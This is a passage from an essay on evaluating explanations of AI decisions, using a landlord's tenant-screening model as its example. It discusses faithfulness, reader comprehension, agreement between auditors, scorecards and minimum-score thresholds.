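Guessing would give 50%. Even with perfect shading, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance, so an accurate explanation wasn't enough. Accuracy still mattered, because nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than three-quarters of the answers right. The difference between the 100% and 85% groups was too uncertain to interpret. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their success only when the shading was perfect, so a satisfaction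 survey would be least informative when the explanations were wrong.

Baer and colleagues invented both the AI and its task, and the lines had no meaning that could guide participants. A tenant reading about rent and income can draw on what they already know. That knowledge can help them notice a mistake, but it can also make a false reason more convincing.

Matching answers are also not enough to show that a statement is faithful. The rental-history rule that matched 90% of the postcode model's decisions would score the same 90 here, and readers might score the same 74. So the evaluator also has to check that changing the stated factor changes the model's answer.

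Evaluators can automate some of this work. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and predicts what the explained model will do in new situations. The researchers then run the explained model to check the predictions, and report the result separately from scores for informativeness, relevance and fluency. This is an easy way to test whether an explanation is accurate, but it doesn't show that people could use it, because a language model may be able to apply an explanation that would confuse a tenant.

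### Whether a second auditor would write the same statement

The example began with an existing statement. If auditors disagree about the model, what the reader learns depends on which auditor wrote that statement.

Suppose five auditors examine the same model. Three write the same statement, which matches the model in 90 of 100 cases, and the other two write a different one, which matches it in 60. If readers apply either statement correctly in 80 cases and the errors are independent, they will predict the model correctly in 74 cases with the first statement and 56 with the second. A company that published only the better result would hide the disagreement. Six of the ten possible pairs of auditors disagree, so Mahale's flip rate would be 60%.

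Agreement has to be measured separately from accuracy, because accurate statements can conflict. Two statements that each match a model in 90 of 100 cases can contradict each other in as many as 20. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Five auditors who all left postcodes out of their analysis might wrongly agree that the landlord's model uses rental history.

### Separate scores or a single index

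A single index would make it easier for a buyer to compare ten products. It could also help a system automatically withhold poor explanations. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) scores an explanation's overall quality from both the machine's side and the human side for this purpose.

An average can conceal a complete failure, however. Here are three invented systems, again with independent errors:

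| System | Statement matches the model | Readers apply it correctly | Pairs of auditors who agree | Average | Readers predict the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| C | 50% | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |

All three systems have the same average, but readers learn something only from system B. System A's explanation is accurate, but people can't use it. System C's is clear but right no more often than a coin toss. Multiplying each system's scores would put B first but would still give A and C the same result, although A needs a clearer letter and C needs a different explanation.

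Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, show how separate scores could work. They are researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, and they propose a scorecard for explanations in medical devices, with four criteria:

- **Consistency:** similar inputs get similar explanations.
- **Plausibility:** the explanation agrees with what experts would point to.
- **Fidelity:** the explanation reflects how the model works, which is another name for faithfulness.
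- **Usefulness:** the explanation helps people do their task.

Lago and colleagues tried the scorecard on heat maps from a model that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms. The heat maps changed noticeably when the researchers altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers did not score usefulness, which requires medical professionals to take part. They also set no pass marks, because different uses may need different ones.

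The proposed order of the tests is a problem for auditors. An explanation has to pass tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before anyone tests its usefulness, so that experts' time isn't wasted. But Lago and colleagues also describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that revealed this would have high fidelity and low plausibility, so it could fail the plausibility test before anyone measured its fidelity. An auditor would want to see that heat map most. Plausibility is worth recording, but an explanation shouldn't have to pass a plausibility test before an auditor sees it.

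Minimum scores are easier to defend than averages. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* and found that accuracy and compliance were prerequisites. A system that lacked either was a liability, however transparent it was. The interviews compared explainability with other business needs, not faithfulness with lay understanding, but the same reasoning applies to letters that the law requires to be accurate, because clear writing can't make up for a false reason.

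The minimums should depend on the purpose. For an inspector investigating discrimination, an evaluator could require high faithfulness and close agreement between auditors, and ignore whether tenants could read the findings. For a letter to an applicant, the evaluator would need a true main reason and evidence that people like the applicant can use it. Both sets of tests can use the same model version, test cases and record of claims. Then, if the inspector finds that a stated reason is false, the landlord knows which letters to correct.

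A landlord could test one template on a sample of applicants, rather than every letter, and then check only that the reasons and figures in each refusal letter are true of the model. That would meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition for using a check without people, as long as the readers and the template stayed much the same. If the landlord rewrote the template, or began letting mostly to students who had only lived in university halls, the landlord would have to repeat the test with readers.
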